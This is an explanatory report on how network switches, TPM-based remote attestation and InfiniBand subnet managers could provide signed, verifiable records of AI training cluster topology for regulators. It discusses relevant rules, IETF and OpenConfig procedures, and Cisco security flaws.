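# Network switches and fabric managers as witnesses of AI cluster topology

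## What a signed statement of cluster topology would say, and who could sign it

Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised processors, called accelerators or GPUs, that work on one job and exchange partial results many times a second. The switches, cables and network cards that carry this data form the cluster's fabric. To deliver the data, the fabric's equipment, or the software that runs it, must keep a record of which devices are connected to which. Engineers call the pattern of connections the topology.

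Regulators and researchers who want to check how companies use AI chips care about topology because the number of chips that can work together largely determines the size of the model a company can train. The network fabric's own record of its topology is one possible source of evidence. For outsiders to rely on that record, some component would have to sign it, and they would need reasons to trust both the signature and the contents.

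### The networks of a cluster

Oracle, which rents out clusters built on Nvidia's GB200 chips, separates three networks in them. The front-end network links servers to storage, other cloud services and sometimes the internet. The back-end network connects the servers and lets one write directly to another's memory with little work for either server's processor. The accelerator interconnect joins GPUs within a server, or across a few servers, at far higher speed. Engineers usually call the back-end network the scale-out network and the accelerator interconnect the scale-up network.

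GPUs can exchange data much faster within a server or rack than through a network card. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives bandwidths for NVLink, Nvidia's GPU-to-GPU connection. A Hopper-generation GPU, which Nvidia sells in servers of eight, has 18 links of 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), or 900 GB/s in total. (The paper also lists 180 GB/s per GPU for eight-GPU servers, which is hard to reconcile with 18 such links.) In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, each of the 72 GPUs has 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s), for a total of about 130 TB/s. GPUs connected this way form an NVLink domain, which has eight GPUs in the server and 72 in the rack. Data leaves the domain through a network card, and a card of 400 gigabits per second, a common size, carries 50 GB/s in each direction. The NVLink totals count both directions, so a GPU in the rack can send the other GPUs 900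 GB/s, eighteen times what the card can send.

Ordinary software already maps part of a cluster's topology. To find the fastest route between GPUs, the system in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* runs Nvidia's diagnostic command on each server at startup, reads the layout of the server's internal bus and lists its cards for InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Operators label each server with its NVLink domain, and the servers report their GPUs to a central scheduler. The procedure uses no signatures and doesn't need them, since the operator has no reason to deceive its own scheduler. An outside inspector who received the same map would have to trust the operator.

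### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own identity and state, which a remote party, the verifier, can check. The verifier might be a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives the device a secret key, which never leaves the hardware, and a matching public key, which anyone may have, or has the device generate both. The part that holds the secret key is called the root of trust because every later step assumes that this part behaves correctly. The manufacturer then signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine device of a given model. It certifies the key used for that signature with a higher key, and so on up to a root key that it publishes. These certificates form the certificate chain.

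When the device starts, it records a hash of its firmware and settings, called a measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. To check the device, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, which the device signs together with its measurements. The verifier follows the certificates up to the published root, checks the signature with the device's public key, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions. The certificates prevent someone from inventing a key and claiming it belongs to a switch, and the random number prevents an operator from changing the firmware and replaying an answer recorded earlier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the same core process for AI chips and adds that the device's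 owner has to share the public key before the device takes any measurements.

A signature proves that the holder of the key signed the data, but a faulty or malicious program could have produced false data, so a verifier also needs evidence about which software the signing device runs. Even a valid attestation from a chip doesn't show how the chip is cabled. In a relay attack, a genuine chip in another building could answer the challenge on behalf of the one in question. Evidence about connections has to come from a component that can observe them. Such a component is a witness when it signs a statement about how other devices connect.

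*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports that many rented accelerators give ordinary tenants no access to the vendor's attestation, even for a single chip. The paper instead infers a GPU's identity from timing. On Nvidia's B200, for example, a memory access that crosses between the chip's two dies takes 30 cycles longer, and that delay is part of the fingerprint. The paper's certificates cover only the internal layout of one GPU and leave out the links between servers.

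### A statement for four servers and two switches

A topology statement lists devices and the links between their ports at a stated time. Oracle already writes such a list for its InfiniBand networks. Each line has six fields: the switch's identifier, the port number, the neighbour's identifier, the neighbour's port, the neighbour's type and the state of the link. The identifiers are GUIDs, 64-bit numbers that InfiniBand devices report about themselves.

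A toy cluster has four servers, each with eight GPUs and one network card, and two switches with four ports each. In Oracle's format, with short names instead of GUIDs and an added speed column, the statement would read as follows.

| Switch | Port | Neighbour | Neighbour's port | Neighbour's type | Link state | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Card 1 | 1 | Network card | Up | 400 Gbit/s |
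| A | 2 | Card 2 | 1 | Network card | Up | 400 Gbit/s |
| A | 3 | B | 3 | Switch | Up | 400 Gbit/s |
| A | 4 | none | – | – | Down | – |
| B | 1 | Card 3 | 1 | Network card | Up | 400 Gbit/s |
| B | 2 | Card 4 | 1 | Network card | Up | 400 Gbit/s |
| B | 3 | A | 3 | Switch | Up | 400 Gbit/s |
| B | 4 | none | – | – | Down | – |

Around the table would go the time, the verifier's random number, a measurement of the signer's software, the signature and the signer's certificates.

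The table lists the link between the switches twice, once from each end, so the verifier can compare the two entries. It includes the two empty ports because a list of live links alone would not show whether the signer had checked the other ports. It lists no GPUs because the scale-out network ends at the network cards. The figure of 32 GPUs therefore depends on a separate record of which server each card is in and which GPUs share its NVLink domain. An operator who falsified that record could put sixteen GPUs behind card 1 without changing the table.

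Oracle found that a customer with full control of a server can change the GUID that identifies the server's network card in the topology. To prevent this, Oracle records every GUID at the factory and gives the network's management program the GUID expected at each port. The program then shuts any link that doesn't match. This protects Oracle from its tenants, but a regulator who doubts the operator would still have to trust the operator's inventory.

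A signed statement can also quickly go out of date. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips and network parts in large clusters fail often enough that any scheme has to allow for replacements. An operator could also move cables an hour after the statement is signed. The verifier would therefore need to request new statements at times the operator cannot predict.

### Why an outsider would want one

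Reports about a training run can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose each of the 32 GPUs had a meter that signed a count of the GPU's operations, and the operator forwarded only 24 of the counts. Every signature would be valid, but the total would be a quarter too low. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting, and it is their main reason for wanting verifiable information on which devices took part in a run. With a topology statement, the verifier knows how many counts to expect.

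Some rules depend directly on how machines are connected. The best-known example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single datacenter, were "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s, or about half that number in 8-bit arithmetic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* refers to it as repealed.

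Because the definition says "transitively", if server 1 connects to switch A, A to B, and B to server 4, then servers 1 and 4 belong to the same cluster even though no cable runs directly between them. In graph theory terms, each device is a point, each link of over 100 Gbit/s is a line, and a cluster is a connected component, meaning everything reachable from a given point along the lines. Its size is the sum of the computing power of its members.

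A statement that is true but incomplete can understate the size of a cluster but never overstate it, because removing links from a graph can split or shrink a component but never enlarge it. In the toy cluster, deleting the link between A and B turns one cluster of 32 GPUs into two of 16. An operator who had to report everything above 24 GPUs could avoid reporting the cluster by leaving out that one link. A partial statement can therefore show that a cluster exceeds a limit, but only a complete one can show that it stays below. Operators under a reporting duty or a cap will usually want to prove that they are below the limit, so they will need a complete statement.

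The order's wording would also have been hard to apply, because it did not specify whether 100 Gbit/s meant the speed of each link or of all the parallel links between two machines combined. Forty cables of 100 Gbit/s each would fall on different sides of the threshold under the two readings. A statement in Oracle's format has no field for speed, so it could not show which side a cluster fell on under either reading.

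No rule in force in the United States in late 2026 seems to copy the order's definition. Most chip rules apply to the individual chip. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, moved certain chips for China to case-by-case licensing if each had a "total processing performance" (TPP, roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Those thresholds don't depend on how a buyer wires the chips together.

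A newer rule does depend on how data centers are connected. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 570 chips at 21,000 TPP each, and it applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers" combined. Sites are linked if operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The test therefore concerns what the link does, whereas the 2023 order set a speed. The law firm advises companies with several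 sites to consider whether they count as linked, and whether to separate the computing power that serves the restricted customers. The Bureau's summary names due diligence on customers as the compliance method. An operator that claims its sites are separate is still making a claim about topology, which at present it would support with paperwork.

The shift from one site to several reflects how companies now build. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial product that joins two data centers 83 kilometres apart over 12 strands of leased fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. Under the 2023 definition, each building would have counted separately, however fast the fibre between them. A topology statement that covered only one building would also miss the connection to the other.

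### Who holds the map

O'Gara and colleagues asked which part of a cluster could monitor its configuration and found a drawback in every candidate. Management software can observe the most. Their examples are all Nvidia's: NCCL, the library through which GPUs exchange data; UFM, which manages InfiniBand networks; and DCGM, which monitors GPUs across a cluster. This software is the easiest source to use if the operator cooperates. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could depend on it, because it may be easy to tamper with. It usually runs on machines the operator controls, and an administrator can alter what it reports. Data centers also mix suppliers and layouts, and each supplier may have its own tools.

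Switches, network cards and AI chips are, or could be, harder to alter, since each can have its own root of trust. But each has limited information about the topology. A server's processor has access to its own internal bus and network interfaces, while a switch or network card receives information only about the devices at the other end of its own cables. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose encrypted links between chips, which have their own drawbacks.

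A verifier can, however, combine these narrow views. Suppose each switch in the toy cluster signs its own four rows. The verifier starts with switch A, whose rows lead to cards 1 and 2 and to switch B. It then challenges B, whose rows lead to cards 3 and 4 and back to A. No row leads to a switch that the verifier has not examined, and the manufacturer's certificates establish that each model has only four ports. If both switches are honest, another device could attach to this network only behind one of the four servers.

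If switch A hides its link to switch B, B's third row still shows it. Hiding a server is easier. To hide server 4, an operator needs only a false row from switch B and no statement from card 4, because no third device can reveal the omission. Links between switches can therefore be checked from both ends, but links to servers can be checked this way only if the network cards also sign. This assumes that the switches' secret keys are safe and that their software reports ports truthfully, and whether those assumptions hold may well differ between InfiniBand, NVLink and Ethernet switches.

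### Proving that nothing else is connected

A witness can point to live links to support a claim that certain devices are connected. The claim that no others are connected also depends on what the witness cannot see, and even a closed list like the one above supports it only within a single network.

The first gap is in the servers, because a server can hold a second network card on a different network without either switch detecting it. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an operator might use this to train one model across two supposedly separate clusters. In data-parallel training, each group of chips works on different data with its own copy of the model, and the groups periodically average their gradients, the corrections to the model that each has computed. A few compromised devices could pass these averages between the clusters, so the operator would need to tamper with only a handful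 of machines instead of all of them. Data can also travel from a GPU through the server's own processor, though more slowly.

An operator also cannot truthfully claim that a cluster has no outside connection, because every server on a front-end network has one. The claim has to include a speed threshold, such as "no other link above 100 Gbit/s". The threshold is hard to choose because it should be the speed below which joint training stops being practical, and researchers keep finding ways to train over slower links. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues expect progress in decentralised training to weaken checks on cluster configuration more than checks on a chip's location.

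*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing power are what the operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task means accounting for the activity of known data centers and establishing that no one has hidden others, or large scattered collections of chips. A topology statement helps with the accounting because it establishes how many chips the operator of a known site must account for. It doesn't help with hidden sites, because verifiers can't challenge switches they don't know about. For those, Baker and colleagues look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal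 they are.

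## How a network switch proves which software it is running

How far a verifier can trust a switch's statement about topology depends on the software that read the ports. Network engineers already have a standard way to check that software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, describes the method in three documents called RFCs.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the roles in any attestation scheme. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (RFC 9683; Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) applies those roles to routers, switches and firewalls that contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip. *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (RFC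 9684; Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2024) specifies the commands a verifier uses to query such a device. RFC 9683 is written for network owners who want to know whether an attacker has altered their equipment. A regulator must also doubt the owner, so some steps that are harmless when the owner does the checking become weak points.

In RFC 9334, the device being checked is called the attester. It produces signed evidence, which a verifier compares with reference values, the approved hashes of the device's software. The manufacturer usually supplies the reference values and also acts as the endorser, which vouches for the device's key. A separate relying party can act on the verifier's conclusion without handling the evidence. For example, a treaty partner could leave the checking to a specialist laboratory and would then need to trust only the laboratory's signature. In RFC 9683, the typical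 verifier is a network management station. In an AI cluster, that station would belong to the operator, so an outsider would have to replace it with another verifier.

### Measured boot and the quote

A switch that follows RFC 9683 leaves the factory with two key pairs in its TPM, and the manufacturer's certificate for each includes the switch's serial number. The identity key shows which switch is at the other end of a connection. The attestation key signs only quotes, which are reports of the TPM's own registers. RFC 9683 separates the keys because an identity key has to sign whatever random data a caller presents, so a compromised switch could use it to sign an invented quote. The shared serial number exposes a compromised switch that presents a genuine quote from a healthy switch as its own, because the certificate behind that quote carries the healthy switch's serial number.

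When the switch starts, it records its software in the TPM's registers. No program can write a value of its choice to them. It can only extend a register, which means that the TPM hashes the old value together with the new measurement and stores the result:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Suppose a register starts at zero, the boot loader has hash b, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, has hash k. After startup the register holds H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ k), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Loading a different kernel, or the same software in a different order, gives a different final value. Only a restart clears the register, so a program that runs later cannot restore the expected value.

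In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next one before starting it, so the boot loader records a malicious kernel's hash before that kernel runs. Measured boot only keeps this record. Secure boot, a separate mechanism, refuses to start software that lacks an approved signature. A switch can use both.

No earlier code can measure the first code that a switch runs. Fedorkow and colleagues say that the verifier therefore has to assume the first measurement is correct. They add that the TPM and its supplier cannot guarantee this first code, so the switch's manufacturer has to protect it by other means, such as firmware that nobody can rewrite.

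Nvidia's InfiniBand switches follow this pattern. Nvidia's *TPM*, a page of the switches' manual, lists register 0 as covering the platform firmware, register 4 the boot loader and kernel, and register 7 the secure boot certificates. A companion page, *TPM Commands*, gives the command that produces a quote and lists the registers a caller may include as 1 to 30. Read literally, that range excludes register 0, which holds the start of the chain. This may be a mistake in the manual, but an inspector would want to test whether a quote can include register 0, because Fedorkow and colleagues warn that an untrustworthy value there puts the whole chain in doubt.

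To check a running switch, the verifier sends it a fresh random number and a list of registers, and can name the certificate whose key should sign. Under RFC 9684, the switch returns a signed quote containing the random number, clock information from the TPM and a combined hash of those registers. The verifier can also request a log of everything the switch measured. It can check the log by repeating the extend operations with the logged hashes and comparing the result with the signed registers. The log needs no signature because the result would not match if an operator had deleted an entry.

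Besides the usual attestation checks, the verifier confirms that the log matches the registers and that the answer arrived within a set time. Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the switch if any check fails.

Reference values are simple to use for early startup, because the firmware, boot loader and kernel load once in a fixed order. Each software release therefore has one correct value per register, which the manufacturer can publish in a signed file. Once the operating system is running, programs start in an unpredictable order. Linux can still record the hash of each program it launches, but the register then has no single correct value, so the verifier has to check a log that may cover thousands of files. A program that reads the switch's ports would normally start at this later stage, and none of the three registers in Nvidia's manual records it.

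### OpenConfig's attestz

OpenConfig, a group of network operators that publishes vendor-neutral management software, has turned the procedure into two services for switch owners, called enrollz and attestz in its *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners*.

During enrolment, the owner's server fetches the two manufacturer certificates from the switch, checks them against the manufacturer's root key and confirms that their serial numbers match. It then issues its own certificates for the same two keys and stores them on the switch. From then on, the owner can check the switch without depending on the manufacturer's certificate authority.

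For attestation, the owner's service sends a random number and receives the owner's certificate, the register values and the signed quote. It checks the signature and compares the registers with expected values, which the manufacturer supplies in advance for each model and software version. The service therefore does not need the log, and OpenConfig acknowledges that this departs from the general IETF procedure. Large switches have two control cards, each with its own TPM, and the service checks both. A card receives credentials for the production network only after it passes.

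OpenConfig recommends measuring everything from the first instruction up to the root file system, which holds the operating system's programs. This covers more than the three registers described in Nvidia's manual. It could include a program that reads ports, if that program is part of the fixed system image.

Commercial switches have begun to support the scheme. In April, Arista, a maker of Ethernet switches, posted Mahabaleshwar's (2026) description of the two services, and Nvidia's manual includes commands for installing an owner's attestation certificate. The project is still active, and OpenConfig (2026) published version 0.6.18 in October.

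An outside verifier, such as a regulator, could reuse most of this but would have to reject the owner's certificates. The owner's certificate authority can sign any key, including one held in ordinary software that signs whatever the owner wants. The verifier would need the manufacturer's original certificate, which Nvidia's switches can still export alongside the owner's.

Even then, the regulator has to trust that the manufacturer enrolled the TPM properly, which OpenConfig lists as a drawback. OpenConfig's alternative method, for switches that ship without such certificates, requires less trust. The manufacturer gives the owner a list of the public half of each TPM's endorsement key, a key pair that identifies the individual chip. The owner's server sends the switch a temporary key, encrypted so that only this TPM can decrypt it. The TPM uses the temporary key to certify its attestation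 key, which shows that both keys are in the same chip. If manufacturers gave regulators the same list, a regulator could run this test itself and would rely on the manufacturer mainly for the record of which chip went into which switch.

### Signing a port table with a TPM

None of these documents defines a topology statement. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude connectivity and geographic location from their procedure, though they suggest that a device's other claims are more credible if the device is sound. According to the interface listing in OpenConfig's *tpm attestz*, an attestz reply has fields for the register values, the quote and its signature, the certificates and the identity of the control card, but none for ports or neighbours.

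The port table would not work as another startup measurement because no manufacturer could publish a reference value for it. Every switch has different neighbours, and the table changes whenever a technician replaces a cable. Settings specific to one device pose the same problem, and OpenConfig advises owners to leave them out of the measurements and to measure the software that checks them.

The same reasoning suggests measuring the program that reads the ports, then linking the table it outputs to a quote. The attestation key signs only quotes, so it cannot sign the table directly. But each quote has a field for the verifier's random number, and the TPM signs whatever that field contains. For switch A in the toy cluster, the exchange would run as follows.

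1. The verifier sends a random number, n.
2. A program that the switch has already measured reads the four ports and writes the table, R.
3. The program computes q = H(n ‖ H(R)).
4. The program asks the TPM for a quote with q in the field meant for the random number.
5. The switch returns R, the quote and the log.

The verifier has n and R, so it can compute q and compare it with the one in the quote. If the operator intercepts the answer and deletes the link to switch B, H(R) changes and q no longer matches.

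The formula hashes everything into one value because the field for the random number is short. RFC 9684 describes random numbers of 20 or 32 bytes and specifies that the device keeps only the leading part of longer ones. If a program put a 32-byte random number before a 32-byte hash of the table, the device would cut off the hash, and the signature would no longer cover the table. Nvidia's command accepts up to 64 bytes, so a design that joins the two values might work on one manufacturer's switch and fail on another's.

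A more serious problem is that the caller chooses the value in this field, both in RFC 9684 and in Nvidia's command. An operator logged in to an unmodified switch could write a false table on a laptop, compute q from that table and the verifier's n, and request an ordinary quote over q. The switch would return a genuine quote with approved register values, and the verifier would accept the false table.

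One remedy is for the switch's software to hash a fixed label into every value before the TPM signs it, with one label for outside requests and another for the switch's own port reports. A caller could then no longer obtain a quote that looks like a port report. This works only if the TPM can't be reached except through that software, so the operator could not have unrestricted administrative access to the switch, which owners usually expect on their own equipment. The verifier would also have to examine the software to confirm that it enforces the restriction, because the software's hash identifies the release but doesn't show how it behaves.

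The random number also does not prove that the port readings are recent. RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) notes that a device may generate the values in its evidence long before signing them. In the exchange above, the verifier learns that something computed q after n arrived, but a badly written program could have read the ports the day before. The measured program therefore has to read the ports after each request arrives.

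Timing matters more when many switches report on one cluster, because an operator could move a cable between one switch's answer and the next. RFC 9334 describes epoch identifiers, which a distributor sends out periodically and many devices include in their evidence until the next one arrives. If the verifier acted as distributor, hundreds of switches could report on the same short interval. A verifier that sent each switch its own random number would have to coordinate the timing itself.

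### A genuine switch, the expected software and a true report

A valid quote over a port table is relevant to three separate claims: that the switch is genuine, that it started the expected software, and that the table is accurate.

The manufacturer's certificate is evidence that the switch is genuine, but strictly it shows only that the attestation key belongs to a TPM that the manufacturer put in a particular switch. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if someone moves that TPM into a counterfeit device, a verifier may be unable to tell the counterfeit from the original. They therefore advise the owner to protect the device physically, but a regulator who suspects the owner can place little trust in that protection.

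RFC 9334 notes that a TPM collects no measurements itself and depends on another component to supply them. An operator who could control the wiring between the two might also send the TPM the hashes of approved software while the switch ran something else. To rule this out, a verifier would need tamper-evident seals, inspections or a security chip inside the same package as the processor. The verifier also has to trust whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a GB200 switch system with several signing parts, and their certificates all lead to Nvidia's own authority.

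The registers and reference values support the claim about which software the switch loaded. Fedorkow and colleagues leave the continuous checking of programs in memory out of scope, and exploiting a flaw in a running program does not change the startup registers. The reference values can also describe altered or faulty software. A manufacturer's signature shows that a release came from the manufacturer, but an insider could have altered the code before the manufacturer signed it, and an authentic release can have bugs.

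Proof that a switch is genuine and runs approved software does not establish that its port table is true. The switch may record that card 1 is on port 1 only because the device there supplied that name, as InfiniBand devices do with their GUIDs. RFC 9334 requires a device to collect its claims in a way that prevents the part being examined from giving false information about itself. A boot loader can meet this requirement when it hashes a kernel, because it reads the kernel's code directly. The requirement is much harder to meet for a topology statement, where the part being examined is another machine at the far end of a cable.

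An operator could also change the reported table without modifying the approved software. Many switches let an administrator label ports, disable them or divide one physical port into several, and the reporting program might copy these settings into its table. A verifier would want the program to report the state of the hardware and list any settings that affect the result.

The IETF's RFC 9334 helps with the problem of the neighbour's identity by treating a large router as a composite device. Each slot signs evidence about its own software, and a main slot gathers this evidence, adds its own evidence about the router's layout and sends everything to the verifier. A cluster's switches and cards could work in a similar way, although the links would run between separate machines. Even within one switch, RFC 9684 leaves open how a verifier learns which TPM belongs to which component.

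RFC 9683 also outlines a peer-to-peer version, in which two routers challenge each other and each checks the other's quote. They could carry the exchange over the protocols that devices already use to identify themselves to neighbours. In the toy cluster, switch A could then report that the device on port 3 holds the key for a particular serial number and runs approved software. This is stronger evidence than a name that the neighbour supplied, but it doesn't rule out a relay attack. RFC 9683 leaves the details of this version to others.

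### Two failures in Cisco equipment

In May 2019 Red Balloon Security disclosed a flaw in Cisco's Trust Anchor, the hardware that supports secure boot in many of its products. The flaw, CVE-2019-1649, let an attacker with administrator rights rewrite the configuration of a chip used in the startup check, so the device could start altered software without detecting it. The flaw affected more than a hundred products, including routers, switches and firewalls. Cisco said it knew of no malicious use. It issued fixes product by product, most of which involved reprogramming the chip on site, and warned that a failure during reprogramming could make the device unusable.

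Exploiting the flaw required administrator rights, which made it less urgent for an ordinary owner, since an intruder first had to break in some other way. This requirement doesn't protect a regulator, because the operator has administrator rights from the start. The flaw also shows why the assumption about the first measurement matters. An affected device is still genuine and its certificates are still valid, but its startup record is unreliable if an attacker has rewritten the part it depends on.

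The second case involved older equipment with no such check. In September 2025 Cisco disclosed that attackers had broken into firewalls in its ASA 5500-X series through previously unknown flaws in the software's remote-access service. On some of them, they had altered the boot firmware so that their code survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco confirmed the altered firmware only on models without secure boot or a Trust Anchor. Several of those models had already passed the end of manufacturer support, and the rest reached it that month.

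On September 25 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to examine their devices for signs of compromise and to disconnect those at the end of support. Cisco released software that checks for the altered firmware and removes it, and urged owners to move to newer hardware and to replace passwords, keys and certificates.

Cisco said it had no evidence of successful attacks on models with secure boot and a Trust Anchor, although some of those models ran software with the same flaws. The hardware check may have helped, but the attackers may also have concentrated on the older models. In a cluster with mixed equipment, switches without a measured startup could not give a verifier any evidence about their software, however new the other switches were.

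The attackers also disabled logging and intercepted administrators' commands on the running firewalls. If an intruder did this on a device with measured boot and left its startup software unchanged, the registers would keep their expected values. The device could then give false reports about itself with valid signatures.

Newer Cisco equipment extends the checks and leaves the owner less control. Cisco's *Nexus Hyperfabric Security White Paper* (2025) describes the 6000 Series switches, which Cisco manages from its cloud service. The Trust Anchor checks the first code before it runs, each later stage must have a valid signature, and the switch stops booting if it finds a modification. The core file system cannot be changed, and the switch and the cloud service verify the software packages at every startup and while the switch runs. Owners cannot install third-party packages, and the local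 console offers only a menu. These restrictions come close to what a signed port report would need, since they give the operator fewer ways to reach the TPM.

Cisco wrote the white paper, so an outsider would want independent tests like the one that uncovered the 2019 flaw. Cisco's cloud service checks each switch's certificate and a fingerprint of its software before it opens a management connection. Cisco therefore makes the switch, supplies the reference values and does the verification. A regulator who relied on the service's result would be trusting Cisco in all three roles, and would need direct access to the switch's evidence to reach its own conclusion.

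## InfiniBand subnet managers

On an InfiniBand network, a single program called the subnet manager discovers every switch and network card, gives each one an address and sets the routes that traffic follows. It therefore already has a complete record of the topology. The devices under one active manager form a subnet. The subnet manager is part of the management software, which O'Gara and colleagues think can observe the most but may be easy to tamper with.

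### How the manager builds its map

Every InfiniBand switch and network card runs a small program, the subnet management agent, that replies to the subnet manager's queries. These queries travel over the same cables as the data. Before a device has an address, the manager has to write the whole path into the packet as a list of ports, one for each step. In its InfiniBand security guide, Nvidia distinguishes this method, called direct routing, from ordinary routing to an address.

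If the manager ran on server 1 of the toy cluster, discovery would go roughly as Misguided Engineering's online explainer *Fabric Initialization* describes it.

1. The manager sends a query out of card 1, and switch A replies with its GUID, its type (switch), its number of ports and the port on which the query arrived.
2. The manager reads the state of A's ports. Ports 2 and 3 are up, and port 4 is down.
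3. It sends one query through A's port 2, which reaches card 2, and another through A's port 3, which reaches switch B.
4. It repeats the process from B, finds cards 3 and 4, and stops when it has followed every live port.

The manager then gives each switch and each card port a local identifier (LID), a 16-bit address valid only inside the subnet. The toy cluster needs six LIDs. Finally, the manager calculates a route to each address and writes a forwarding table into each switch. Switch A's table would direct traffic for card 3, card 4 and switch B out of port 3.

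The subnet manager keeps checking the map while it runs. In a light sweep it looks only for changes, such as a port that has come up. Since version 5.24, Nvidia's manager has done this by reading a table of port states from each switch, according to Nvidia's *MLNXSM (InfiniBand Subnet Manager) Utility Release Notes*. Any important change triggers a heavy sweep, in which the manager rediscovers the whole subnet. A switch can also trigger one by sending an alert when a port goes up or down. Misguided Engineering's *Subnet Manager* notes that a heavy sweep can briefly affect traffic, so a verifier who demanded one before every statement could affect the cluster's traffic each time.

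Because the routes depend on the map, an operator can't run a cluster on a badly wrong one. If the map lacked card 4, that card would have no address, and server 4 could not use this network for training. An inventory, by contrast, can be wrong for years without affecting anything. But the operator could still sign a different map from the one the cluster uses, or sign the real map during a few minutes when server 4 is disconnected.

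### Where the manager runs

A subnet can contain several managers, but only one is active. When the network starts, the manager with the highest priority becomes active, or the one with the lowest GUID if priorities are tied. The others stand by in case the active manager fails.

One reason for central control is to prevent deadlock. An InfiniBand switch holds a packet until the next switch has room for it. If the routes form a loop, every switch in the loop can end up waiting for the next, and traffic stops. Nvidia's manual for the open-source manager OpenSM describes a routing method that prevents this by ranking the switches and banning any route that goes up the ranking after going down. A program needs a map of the whole network to assign those ranks. According to Nvidia's security guide, central control also stops individual servers from changing the network's settings.

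OpenSM is a program that runs on a server attached to the fabric. Nvidia sells Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which includes a subnet manager, as software or installed on an appliance. Some switches can also run a subnet manager. Nvidia's *Subnet Manager* describes one that handles up to 2,048 nodes and is off by default. This manager doesn't support adaptive routing, which moves traffic to less busy paths, or SHARP, which lets switches add up data from many GPUs as it passes through them. Large AI clusters benefit from both features, so their subnet manager will usually run on a server or an appliance.

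The operator administers that computer, so it gives an outsider less protection than a locked-down switch might.

### What the map rests on

The subnet manager gets most of its data from devices' replies. A card stores its GUID in flash memory and sends it when the manager queries it. It is therefore important to know whether the GUID can be false, and Nvidia has published two rather different answers.

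Nvidia's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* says that hard-coded GUIDs make spoofing "nearly impossible". But Oracle found that a customer can change them, as described earlier, and Nvidia's own security guide warns that an untrusted card may return a false GUID. The guide recommends that the subnet manager not rely on the reply. It also warns that a compromised card may misreport its type and pose as a switch. Such a card might then reply on behalf of devices that don't exist.

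The *Setting GUIDs and MACs* page of Nvidia's firmware manual documents a command for changing a card's GUIDs. Some server makers install cards with blank identifiers and use the command to fill them in later. On some card generations, Nvidia's tool also displays the original factory GUID, but a verifier could use that value only if it were signed.

The "nearly impossible" claim is wrong for a customer with administrator rights, and even more so for an operator who owns the cards. It may be fair for an ordinary program on a well-managed server, because such a program has no access to these settings.

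Nvidia's security guide describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens that take no part in cryptographic operations. The most important one for topology is the management key, a 64-bit number that the manager stores in each device. If a later request contains the wrong key, the device drops the request and can alert the manager. This check protects a switch from an impostor manager, but a card that holds the right key can still reply with a false GUID.

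The keys also can't prove to a third party that a message is genuine, as a signature can. The subnet manager holds a copy of every device's management key, so an operator could forge any message those keys protect. The key also travels inside the packets, so anyone who can capture a packet could copy it.

Nvidia's marketing is less careful on this point. Its announcement of one-click security settings for UFM describes customers sharing a fabric as "cryptographically and logically separated", but the security guide describes a check in which hardware compares a 16-bit number in each packet with a stored list. That may be strong protection against customers, who can't edit the list, but it involves no encryption or signature that an outsider could check.

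### Oracle's defence against its own customers

Oracle rents out whole GB200 servers and gives customers full administrative control of them. Oracle explains that InfiniBand's designers assumed a single trusted organisation, so the company had to add protections.

The main threat involves partitions, which are groups of ports that are allowed to exchange traffic. Oracle gives each customer's cluster its own partition and defines its members by GUID. A customer who copied another customer's GUID might try to join that customer's partition. At best, the subnet manager would detect the duplicate and disable both cards, which would also cut off the customer whose GUID was copied.

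Oracle addresses this with the static topology file described earlier. The company's control software combines the GUIDs recorded at the factory with the cabling plan so that the file covers every link. When a GUID doesn't match, the subnet manager disables only that port, so the customer whose GUID was copied stays connected.

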